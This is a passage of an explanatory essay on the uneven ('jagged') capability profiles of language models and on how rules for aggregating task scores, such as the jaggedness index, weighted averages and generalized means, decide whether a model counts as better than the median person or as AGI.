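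A direct test would give a model and a group of ordinary office workers the same month of work under the same managers. It would count the mistakes that reached clients and the hours the managers spent preventing other mistakes. A model that matched the median worker on both measures would meet the critic's standard, no matter how often its first attempts failed.

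## What a jagged profile is, and how it is measured

Language models can complete one task and fail another that looks almost the same to a person. Researchers call this jaggedness, the degree to which a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from that of people. Evaluators can see it in a capability profile, which lists a system's results by task or ability, but not in a single combined score.

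Jaggedness occurs at three scales:

- between abilities, as when GPT-5 scored 100 percent on working memory for text and zero for sound;
- between neighboring tasks within one ability, as when a model writes one original list of words but can't write 40 different ones;
- between near-identical prompts, as when chatbots counted the r's in "strawberry" but failed once someone misspelled it with an extra r.

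The word lists come from a creativity test that asks for ten words as unrelated in meaning as possible. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 ranked first of 55 models on it. But GPT-5.4 included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists and used only 98 different words out of a possible 400. Command R+, which ranked lower, used 351. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) found that OpenAI's models improved strongly at general creativity but seemed to level off at scientific creativity, where Anthropic's did relatively better. Models that did well at one kind of creativity still usually did well at the other.

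Differences in accuracy between near-identical prompts are the hardest to detect. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, notes that small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. A model that correctly answers half the versions of every question gets the same score as one that correctly answers every version of half the questions. An evaluator can tell the two models apart only by asking each question in several ways.

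### From Moravec's paradox to the consultants' experiment

The roboticist Hans Moravec described an early form of the problem in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but they couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. Moravec attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people find them effortless even though they take far more computation than abstract reasoning, which evolved recently.

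Language models are uneven in a new way that Moravec's paradox doesn't predict. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites GPT-3, which in 2020 could do complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, the first thing computers did well.

The word "jagged" caught on after an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which Dell'Acqua and colleagues described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. Roughly half did 18 tasks involved in inventing and marketing a new shoe. The others used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in.

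GPT-4 helped the consultants a lot with the shoe tasks. Those who had it completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40 percent higher. But it made them less accurate on the brand question, which about 84 percent of the consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with it.

Both assignments are ordinary consulting work, and a consultant would have had little reason to expect AI to help with one and hurt with the other. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the brand question because GPT-4 would get it wrong. The experiment therefore shows that such tasks existed in 2023, but not how common they were. It also measured people working with a model, so the wrong answers partly reflect how readily the consultants trusted it.

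### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

In January 2026, Morris and eight colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to put a number on jaggedness. An evaluator first picks a list of tasks and measures how a group of people does on each. Let *μ* be the people's average score on a task, *σ* their standard deviation (a measure of how widely their scores spread), and *x* the model's score. The model's z-score is

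*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

A z-score of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, the model scored higher than about 84 percent of people.

Some tasks would produce absurd z-scores. Nearly all adults would score zero at translating Finnish, for example, so a competent model could score hundreds of standard deviations above the mean. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the z-scores at a limit *C*. If *C* is 3, anything above 3 counts as 3, and anything below −3 counts as −3. They suggest setting the limit at a meaningful human level, such as the 99th percentile (2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1).

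The clipped z-scores make up the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, *J*, is their standard deviation:

*J* = √( (1/*N*) × Σ (*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² )

where *N* is the number of tasks, *zᵢ* is the clipped score on task *i* and *z̄* is the average of the clipped scores. *J* ranges from 0, when the model is equally far above or below people on every task, to *C*, when half its scores are at the upper limit and half at the lower. Subtracting the previous model's *J* from the new one's shows whether a series of models is getting smoother (a negative result) or more jagged.

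Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two tests and two Gemini models that are now well behind the leaders. On AIME 2025, a math contest, humans average 6.24 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of colored-grid puzzles, humans average 64.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 22.8.

| Model | AIME score | *z* | ARC score | *z* | Average *z* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
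| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is half of 3.01, or 1.50. *J* is about 0.6 lower for Gemini 3 Pro because that model improved much more on the puzzles than in math.

### Testing the index

*J* measures how uneven a system's abilities are, regardless of their overall level. A system one standard deviation below the human average on every task has a *J* of 0. A system whose z-scores range from 0.1 to 3 is jagged, even though it is above the human average on every task. The index therefore can't show whether models match the median human across text tasks (premise 2). Morris and colleagues intend it to accompany measures of overall level, and they point out that human-level AI need not be human-like.

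The example also shows how the maximum scores on tests can distort the index. A perfect model would score 15 on AIME, a z-score of 2.50, and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a z-score of only 1.57 because people do better on that test. Its *J* would be 0.47, compared with 0.52 for a model that failed every question. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to the maximum in math, so almost any further progress had to come from the puzzles and make its profile look smoother.

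A bigger problem is that the two human averages come from different populations. AIME is open only to high school students who did well in an earlier contest, and Morris and colleagues call its baseline an expert one. The ARC average comes from a much broader sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore scored about two standard deviations above the average of these selected students on AIME, and about one below the average of the broader sample on ARC.

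If ordinary adults were the baseline for both tests, the math z-score would almost certainly reach the limit of 3, because most adults would solve very few AIME problems. *J* would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro would still have the smoother profile, but both models would look considerably more jagged.

Two tasks are also far too few, and adding more helps only if they are well chosen. Suppose a model has a z-score of 1.99 on its strong tasks and −1.02 on its weak ones. Its *J* is 1.50 if half the tasks are weak, 1.20 if 2 in 10 are, and 0.66 if 1 in 20 is, which would be a smoother profile than Gemini 3 Pro's. A company could therefore lower its model's *J* by adding tests of things the model does well, without improving its weak areas.

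Morris and colleagues discuss three kinds of task list. Lists of human cognitive abilities are short, with 10 to 20 main categories, but they may leave out skills that only machines have, and nobody has confirmed that high scores on them carry over to real work. Lists of practical skills are easier for users to understand but can be very long. One European list has about 14,000 skills, and any selection from it is partly arbitrary. Lists based on what people use AI for are useful for economic policy, but they would tend to leave out tasks that models do so badly that people have stopped asking for them.

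Morris and colleagues say that they use the example only to illustrate the method and are not endorsing these two benchmarks. The figures 1.50 and 0.91 are likewise best treated as sample arithmetic, not as findings about Gemini.

### Why models might be jagged

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, treats jaggedness as a result of patchy knowledge. In his model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the correct answers at randomly scattered points. It estimates the answers between known points, and its error is largest halfway between them. Users can't see where the known points are, so they can't tell which answers are reliable.

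Gans compares this to a bridge that rests on pylons. Suppose the distances between pylons alternate between 2 meters and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the walk on the long, sagging spans. The average span under the walker's feet is therefore

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The effect is larger when the points are scattered randomly. The gap that a typical task falls into is then twice as long as the average gap, and the expected error doubles too. A benchmark that gives every gap equal weight, for example by asking one question per topic, would therefore make a model's error look half as large as it is in use.

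Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 meter and 4 meters. Every part of the bridge is at least as safe as before, but people still spend 80 percent of the walk on the longer spans. By analogy, the model predicts that as AI systems grow, more training reduces their errors without changing the relative unevenness of those errors.

That prediction assumes that new knowledge is added at random. A developer who found the longest gaps and filled them first would make the AI model less jagged, and Gans treats this as a separate way to improve it. He tests none of this on a real system. He cites the consultants' experiment as consistent with his theoretical model, but almost any theory of uneven performance would also fit that experiment.

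Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, look for the cause of uneven abilities in training. Training changes a model in many small steps, each reducing its errors on whatever the developers chose to reward. Shu and Wei work out how much each step improves each ability, and treat the total amount of change as limited. Abilities that the reward barely depends on receive little of it.

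Suppose the training objective gives almost all its weight to predicting the next word and 1 percent to staying consistent over a long project. An ability that helps only with consistency would improve about a hundredth as fast as it would if consistency had full weight. Improving one ability leaves less of the budget for the others, unless they share internal machinery, in which case they can improve together.

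Several testable predictions follow:

- uneven training effort early on should predict later jaggedness better than the size of the model does;
- a larger model with the same narrow objective should be better overall but still jagged;
- rewarding neglected abilities directly should revive them;
- spreading the effort more evenly should reduce jaggedness, at some cost to the model's best abilities.

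Shu and Wei haven't tested these predictions and call for experiments that track effort during real training runs. Their main proof also has a gap. They show that each ability gains at least a certain amount per unit of effort, and conclude that uneven effort must produce uneven gains. But if a unit of effort can yield from 1 to 2 units of gain, an ability that gets 1 unit of effort and one that gets 2 could both gain 2. The conclusion is plausible, but it needs the stronger assumption that effort is about equally productive throughout training.

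*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) investigates the causes of jaggedness experimentally, using a layered task built for the purpose. Its learning hypothesis comes from its author's own theory rather than from Gans or from Shu and Wei.

### Ability profiles for the workplace

The two explanations imply different patterns of weakness. If knowledge is scattered at random, each model should have its own weak spots, but if the training objective causes them, models trained in similar ways should share them. Prunty and colleagues' August 2026 study of workplace tasks provides evidence on this.

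They assembled 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate how much each question demands of various mental abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. They dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged those that usually occurred together, which left eight. They then gave the questions to six AI systems from Google and OpenAI, and used a statistical model to infer each system's level of each ability from which questions it answered correctly. The table gives averages for the six systems. A system that scores one point higher on an ability can handle demands about 2.7 times as great.

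| Ability | Correct answers on questions that need it | Inferred level |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 59% | 5.6 |
| Social cognition | 65% | 4.1 |
| Language | 59% | 4.0 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 59% | 3.7 |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 56% | 3.2 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 57% | 2.0 |
| Instrumental reasoning (about objects and their uses) | 57% | 1.2 |
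| Object permanence (tracking things out of sight) | 46% | 0.3 |

All six systems had similarly shaped profiles, with larger differences between abilities than between systems. This is evidence for shared causes such as the training objective. It doesn't rule out Gans's account, though, because companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may also share the same gaps in knowledge.

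The inferred levels are less certain than they look. Language and planning have nearly the same share of correct answers, 59 and 57 percent, but their inferred levels are two points apart. Most questions need several abilities, so the statistical model has to infer which ability caused each failure. It is least reliable at separating the three lowest-ranked abilities from the others. In simulations, it recovered the shape of made-up profiles well, but the simulated systems followed the same assumptions as the model.

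In the same study, 410 employees each chose five important activities from their work and divided 100 points among the abilities that a "robot helper" would need for each one. Planning, general knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to do things ranked highest for nearly every activity. The systems are strong in some of these but weak in planning, and that weakness affects most jobs even though planning is only one row among eight.

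No humans took the test, so the profiles show that the systems are better at some things than at others, but not where they are above or below people. Both the definition of jaggedness and premise 2 require that comparison. Prunty and colleagues hope to test human workers on some of the same questions. They tested the models without the tools and external memory that a harness supplies, and these could make up for some of the weaknesses.

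### Does "jagged" only mean "unlike us"?

Morris and colleagues describe jaggedness as an inherently human-centered idea. Under their definition, a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people is smooth, however uneven it is in other respects. A skeptic could conclude that the word expresses only a point of view, since people have a very jagged profile when measured against a calculator. Most people can recognize a friend from behind but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers.

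Researchers can define jaggedness without comparing models with people. Shu and Wei measure how much a model's gains during training vary from one ability to another. But this requires deciding how many points of improvement in chess equal one point in translation. Human scores provide a common unit, which is a practical reason to use them even if people aren't the standard for intelligence.

Individual people's abilities are uneven too, but only to a limited degree. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern across many kinds of mental tests. John Carroll reanalyzed more than 400 sets of test results in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and found a general factor behind them, along with narrower abilities. The correlations are far from perfect, so many people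 are good with words and poor with numbers, but few are excellent at one mental test and terrible at another.

These correlations make it possible to estimate how jagged a typical person is. Suppose all tests correlate with each other at *r*, and apply the index to one person's z-scores on *N* tests. The average value of *J*² is

(1 − *r*) × (1 − 1/*N*)

If *r* is 0.4, a plausible value for a varied set of tests, this gives a typical *J* of about 0.55 with two tests and about 0.77 with a great many. A person with a *J* of 0 would be very unusual, even though the average of the whole group has that value.

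By this estimate, about 1 person in 170 would have a gap between two tests as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's (*J* = 1.50), and about 1 in 10 would have one as large as Gemini 3 Pro's (*J* = 0.91). The comparison is rough because the baselines don't match, but it suggests that Gemini 3 Pro's gap is within the normal human range and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is well outside it.

People's abilities are uneven too, so unevenness alone doesn't distinguish models from people. A more useful difference is how well one ability predicts another. Human abilities correlate, so when a person does well on a hard task, it is fairly safe to infer that they can do easier ones, but the same inference is much riskier for a model.

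Models' scores on different tasks also correlate, as the two kinds of creativity did, but this only means that a better model tends to be better at most things. Every model could still have the same weakness, and ranking them against each other would not reveal it.

### Will jaggedness fade?

Morris and colleagues expect models to stay jagged, but concede that the jaggedness may be temporary, since a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, also argued in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that models' abilities would stay uneven.

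The most specific argument that the jagged profile is permanent concerns how companies now train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, and the developers reward it when a check shows that the answer is right. BCG argued in 2026 that this works very well for math and programming but poorly for questions like whether to launch a product, where the answer may not be known for years and may still be disputed then. If so, more training of this kind would widen the gap between tasks that have checkable answers and tasks that don't. METR's finding in November that models did worse on tasks that call for judgment fits this argument.

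BCG adds that today's models generally don't learn on the job, and that supplies of high-quality text, electricity and chips are limited. It says that AI has become more jagged in software engineering, where models now write much of the code but can't take responsibility for the design of a whole system, but it gives no measurement of jaggedness. BCG also has a commercial interest in the question, because it advises companies on combining people with AI, and they wouldn't need that advice if AI could do everything. Its definition of AGI requires virtuoso skill across the full range of human abilities, so its doubts about AGI are weak evidence about whether models match the median person.

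*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which larger models helped people more with analysis than with carrying out multi-step procedures. This is consistent with a widening gap, but the models date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

Other evidence suggests that the unevenness is fading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the average person on ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro scored above, and GPT-6 Astra has since passed the median player on the harder games of ARC-AGI-3. In the workplace study, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, where the other systems were weak and the next best scored 2.37. But object permanence and instrumental reasoning remained among Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest abilities.

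Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultants' experiment, suggested in *The Shape of AI* (2025) that one weak ability can hold back an entire job, and that progress often comes when developers fix it and the model's existing related abilities suddenly become useful. He evidently doesn't think jaggedness rules out AGI, since he titled another piece *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*.

The two sides may be predicting different things. Doubling the pylons on Gans's bridge leaves the relative unevenness unchanged, but it brings every span under 5 meters, so someone who needs that can now cross safely. Models could likewise remain far better at math than at office politics while their weakest text skills rise above the median person's. Premise 2 requires only that the weakest skills improve, so its defenders can accept that the strongest will always be better.

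Changes in the index *J* don't reliably show whether a model has become more or less uneven, either. Once a model is more than *C* standard deviations above people on every task, clipping sets all its scores to *C* and *J* falls to 0, however uneven the model still is. The choice of new tests, by contrast, tends to raise *J*. The ARC-AGI benchmarks use tasks chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI, and new tasks replace them when models catch up. A model judged by the newest tests will therefore tend to look jagged, even if its weaknesses on the old ones have disappeared.

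## What "better than humans across tasks" can mean

Because models' abilities are so uneven, whether they beat people "across" text tasks depends on how one combines many results into a single verdict. A rule for doing this is called an aggregation rule. Five are common:

- every task: the system beats the person on each one;
- most tasks: the system beats the person on more than half;
- average: the system has the higher mean score;
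- value-weighted average: the same, but each task counts in proportion to its economic value;
- floor: none of the system's scores falls below a set minimum.

The scores below are invented. The system is jagged, and the person has the median score on each task.

| Task | System | Median person | Share of economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a report | 95 | 60 | 10% |
| Write a letter of complaint | 90 | 60 | 10% |
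| Answer questions about a contract | 85 | 50 | 10% |
| Plan a colleague's trip by email | 50 | 60 | 30% |
| Handle a client's emails for six months | 10 | 70 | 40% |

The five rules disagree about whether this system is better than the person.

| Rule | System | Median person | Does the system pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Wins 3 of 5 | Wins 2 of 5 | No |
| Most tasks | Wins 3 of 5 | Wins 2 of 5 | Yes |
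| Average | 66 | 60 | Yes |
| Value-weighted average | 46 | 63 | No |
| Floor of 40 | Lowest score 10 | Lowest score 50 | No |

The system wins on average because it leads by a total of 100 points on the first three tasks and trails by a total of 70 on the other two. Its excellent summaries still don't help a client whose emails go unanswered.

OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which weights tasks by their economic value. The system fails by that standard because it outperforms humans only on tasks worth 30 percent of the total. But the weights can change while the system stays the same. Morris and colleagues point out that the economic value of tasks varies with time and place, and that AI will probably change it a great deal. If software made summaries almost free, the tasks it did badly would make up a larger share of the total value.

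The result of the floor rule depends on where the evaluator sets the floor. The system would pass with a floor of 5, and the median person would fail with a floor of 55.

### Splitting one task into three

An evaluator has to decide what counts as one task. Suppose one evaluator replaces the six months of emails with three tasks: remembering what the client said, chasing unanswered messages and adapting to the client's preferences. The system scores 10 on each and the person scores 70. Another evaluator keeps the emails as one task but splits summarizing into reports, meetings and news articles, each with the same scores as the original summarizing task.

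| List of tasks | Tasks the system wins | System's average | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 3 of 5 | 66 | 60 |
| Emails split into three | 3 of 7 | 50 | 63 |
| Summaries split into three | 5 of 7 | 74 | 60 |

The first split reverses the result of both the count and the average, and the second makes the system's lead look much larger, even though the system's work would be the same in all three cases.

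One remedy is to divide the old task's weight among the new ones, which leaves a weighted average unchanged. But the evaluator still has to justify the original weights.

Listing the same failure three times doesn't affect the every-task and floor rules, but splitting tasks more finely can make them stricter. The system's 85 on contract questions might be the average of 100, 100 and 55 on three kinds of question, and the person's 50 the average of 40, 40 and 70. The system would then beat the person on contract questions as a whole but lose on the third kind. With a long enough list of tasks, nearly any system would lose to the median person on at least one.

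In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) formally define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn from some distribution, which is a weighted average. They then show that an average alone isn't enough, because it changes with the choice of tasks, and because two models can have the same average when one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest ones.

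Dhar and colleagues therefore recommend sorting tasks by difficulty and examining how success declines as they get harder, which would separate the two models. They also propose a single number for generality, the inverse of how widely a model's successes are spread over the levels of difficulty. By their formula, a system that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 2 is eight times as general as one that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 8, even though the second system can do everything the first can. The number therefore makes sense only for comparing systems that are about equally capable overall.

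### Few people are above the median on everything

Very few people could beat the median person on every ability, so requiring this of a machine is much stricter than requiring it to be a bit better than a typical person.

Suppose there are ten abilities and that they are independent, so that knowing how good someone is at one tells you nothing about the others. Half of all people are above the median on each. The share above the median on all ten is

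(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Real abilities are correlated, which makes it easier to be good at everything. Suppose that each ability follows a bell curve, that the ten are jointly normal, and that every pair has a correlation of 0.5. A person's score on ability *i* can then be written as

*Xᵢ* = (*G* + *Eᵢ*) / √2

Here *G* is a general component that affects all ten abilities, and *Eᵢ* affects only ability *i*. All eleven components are independent and follow a standard bell curve centered on zero. Any two abilities share only *G*, which accounts for half the variance of each, so their correlation is 0.5.

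The person is above the median on ability *i* when *G* + *Eᵢ* is greater than zero, which means *G* is greater than −*Eᵢ*. The person is therefore above the median on all ten abilities exactly when *G* is greater than every one of the ten −*Eᵢ* values. Since the bell curve is symmetrical, −*Eᵢ* follows the same curve as *Eᵢ*, so *G* and the ten −*Eᵢ* values are eleven independent draws from one curve. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability that *G* is the largest is 1 in 11.

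With a correlation of 0.4, the share falls to about 6 percent. It also falls as the number of abilities grows. For *N* abilities correlated at 0.5, the share is 1/(*N* + 1), so 1 person in 101 would be above the median on all of 100 abilities.

Under either assumption, a person with an exactly average total can't be above average on all ten abilities, because any above-average ability must be offset by a below-average one. A machine that fails a test requiring this may still be as capable as a typical person, who would fail it too.

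One objection to demanding definitions of AGI is the title of a LessWrong post, *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*. A commenter on the post suggests that a strong AGI should do every computer task as well as the median human with appropriate training. Requiring training gets around the problem that most adults can't write Finnish or draft contracts. But half of the trained people would still be below the median on each task, so hardly anyone would pass on all of them. The commenter also recalls a chart in which the first system to reach human level on every task is far above human level on most tasks.

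Passing such a test can also be less impressive than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten of their faculties can match at least half of the human sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the half it beats at reasoning isn't the same half it beats at memory. A system barely above every median matches or beats on all ten faculties only the people who are below the median on all ten. With correlations of 0.5 between faculties, this is again 1 person in 11, and the other ten would each be better than the system on at least one faculty.

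A minimum below the median is probably closer to what people mean by a machine with no serious gaps. The table shows the share of people who would pass if the minimum for every ability were the median or the 10th percentile.

| Minimum for all ten abilities | Independent abilities | Every pair correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10th percentile | 35% | 60% |

If abilities are correlated at 0.5, most people would pass with the lower floor. A system with no ability in one of the ten areas would still fail.

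### The ten abilities in "A Definition of AGI"

The best-known attempt to turn a list of broad human abilities into an AGI score is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 colleagues released in October 2025. His colleagues on the paper include Gary Marcus, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who compiled the list. The paper defines an AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency".

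The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which builds on John Carroll's analysis of mental test results and underlies most major intelligence tests today. Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability 10 points and define AGI as a total of 100. They leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
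| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

An earlier version gave GPT-5 a total of 58. The definition's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so they don't show how 2026 models would score.

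Each ability has several parts. Reasoning, for example, includes deduction, planning, working out what another person believes, and adapting to an unstated rule. The tests of memory storage include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier that day and following a formatting standard discussed that week.

GPT-5 earned 36 of 40 points, or 90 percent, on the four abilities closest to ordinary written work (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning). Someone who considers only short text tasks could fairly call it close to a well-educated adult. But the wide reading of "text task" includes long tasks, which also need memory, so it doesn't justify excluding the other six abilities.

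Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, described GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. Khoja, one of the definition's 33 authors, estimated a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half the points for memory storage, even with perfect scores on everything else.

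Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fill most of the gaps, but thought that learning continually from experience would take a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. Because some points take more work to earn than others, "halfway" is a misleading measure of the remaining effort.

### Objections to the score

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total "could be misleading". A system could score 90 while being unable to store new memories. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total. This solves the problem for readers of the paper, but most news reports and arguments about AGI mention only the total.

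They also concede that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would have 57 of 110 points, or 52 percent. Without memory storage, it would have 57 of 90, or 63 percent. These changes are modest because GPT-5 had several other weaknesses. A model with no points for memory storage and full marks on everything else would score 82 percent if memory storage counted double and 100 percent if it were left out.

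Burnell and colleagues say that existing efforts to measure progress toward AGI, including the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything they test, including calculus, art history and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Few people would score 100, and nobody knows what the median adult would score, so GPT-5's total of 57 doesn't show whether it was above or below the median.

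A zero on one part of the test doesn't always mean that a model can't do the task, either. GPT-5 got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Khoja and Hiscott report that it hallucinated on more than 30 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. That is a bad result, but the model didn't make something up on many of the other questions. They add that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated much less and came close to human rates, so not all language models had this gap.

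Forrester, a consultancy, criticizes Marcus for citing ten requirements from a bet, instead of the definition he had helped write, when he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Several of the requirements seemed to Forrester closer to superintelligence. Marcus could still be right about Astra, but his critics can't check his verdict against the definition's score if he judges by other criteria.

### Averages that punish weak abilities

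Fares Fourati proposes a different way to add up the ten scores in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He objects that the ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones, and he replaces it with a family of generalized means. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *sₙ*, the generalized mean is

*Mₚ* = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *sₙ*ᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how much a strength can offset a weakness. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

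For the invented system with scores of 95, 90, 85, 50 and 10, the harmonic mean is

5 / (1/95 + 1/90 + 1/85 + 1/50 + 1/10) = 5 / 0.153 = 33

The last fraction, 1/10, makes up about two-thirds of the sum in the denominator, so the worst task largely determines the result. The next table compares the invented system with the invented median person and also includes the two real models. The models' scores are percentages from Fourati's paper, which uses the earlier total of 58 for GPT-5.

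| Exponent *p* | Invented system | Median person | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 66 | 60 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 52 | 60 | 0 | 16 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 33 | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus infinity (lowest score) | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The person's scores are all similar, so their result hardly changes until the last row. The system is ahead of the person when *p* is 1, level at 0.5 and behind at lower values. Anyone who says the system is better or worse than the person overall has in effect chosen a value of *p*.

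Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7 percent for GPT-4 and 24 percent for GPT-5. He considers using only the lowest score impractical because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. He thinks even the harmonic mean is too harsh on systems that have made real but uneven progress.

The main technical weakness is how the formula handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant. GPT-5's score of 16 percent comes from treating its memory storage as one millionth of the human level. If he had used 1 percent of the human level instead, GPT-5 would have scored 39 percent. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish one millionth from 1 percent, so the difference between the two scores depends on an arbitrary choice of constant.

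For the same reason, a modest improvement in memory greatly raises the geometric and harmonic means. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average rises only from 58 to 61, but its geometric mean rises from 16 to 55 and its harmonic mean from almost zero to 50. Such large increases may be reasonable if poor memory is limiting everything else, but they would greatly overstate the improvement if the new memory helped with only a few tasks.

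Fourati argues that 24 percent is more realistic than 58 because GPT-5 solved only about 10 to 18 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version. But the share of puzzles a model solves is not the same as the share of human ability it has, and a different benchmark would support a different number. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 59.7 percent on MindCube, a test of spatial memory, very close to 58.

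Fourati also applies stricter averages within each of the ten abilities, so the score again depends on how tasks are split. GPT-5's 70 percent for reasoning includes a zero for adapting to unstated rules. The geometric mean of its reasoning scores is 19 percent if the parts keep their original weights and 5 percent if they count equally. He takes this as a sign that even 24 percent is too generous. It also shows that a critic can push almost any uneven system's score toward zero by dividing the abilities finely enough.

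Some people would also score low under this formula. Suppose a blind historian scored zero on visual processing and 100 on the other nine abilities, leaving out their visual parts. Her ordinary average would be 90, but her geometric mean would be 25 with Fourati's constant, and her harmonic mean would be practically zero. Nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. A low generalized mean can therefore reveal a gap, but showing that the gap matters takes a separate argument.

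Fourati accepts that no single number captures general intelligence and recommends publishing the ordinary average alongside his measure. He says a low score indicates fragility on tasks that combine several abilities and doesn't mean a system can't generalize.

### Does the weakest ability set the level?

On the floor view, a system is only as general as its weakest ability. Morris and colleagues say the floor of a system's general capability determines its level of progress toward AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose worst parts limit its power however good the others are. On the compensation view, strengths and tools can make up for gaps, as a notebook makes up for a poor memory.

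Each view fits some tasks. Suppose a job needs reading, reasoning and memory, and a system gets these parts right 99, 95 and 20 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and all three parts must go right, the system succeeds only 19 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.20). Perfect reading and reasoning would raise that to just 20 percent. But if saved notes raise the memory part to 85 percent, the system succeeds 80 percent of the time, even though the model's own memory is no better.

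Fourati defends the floor view partly by pointing out that human abilities are correlated. But this shows only that people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, not that losing one ability would disable the rest. The example of the blind historian suggests that it often doesn't. Fourati also cites more relevant evidence from studies that found that limits on working memory and processing speed can hold back reasoning and learning. These studies don't show whether the same is true of language models.

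The two sides disagree most about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues use "capability contortions" to mean cases where a system relies on one strength to hide a weakness, as when a model rereads a long record of past conversations, using working memory in place of long-term memory. They argue that this takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and doesn't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They also say that a model that looks up facts online still can't recall them reliably by itself, and that a search engine can't replace a memory of the model's own experiences.

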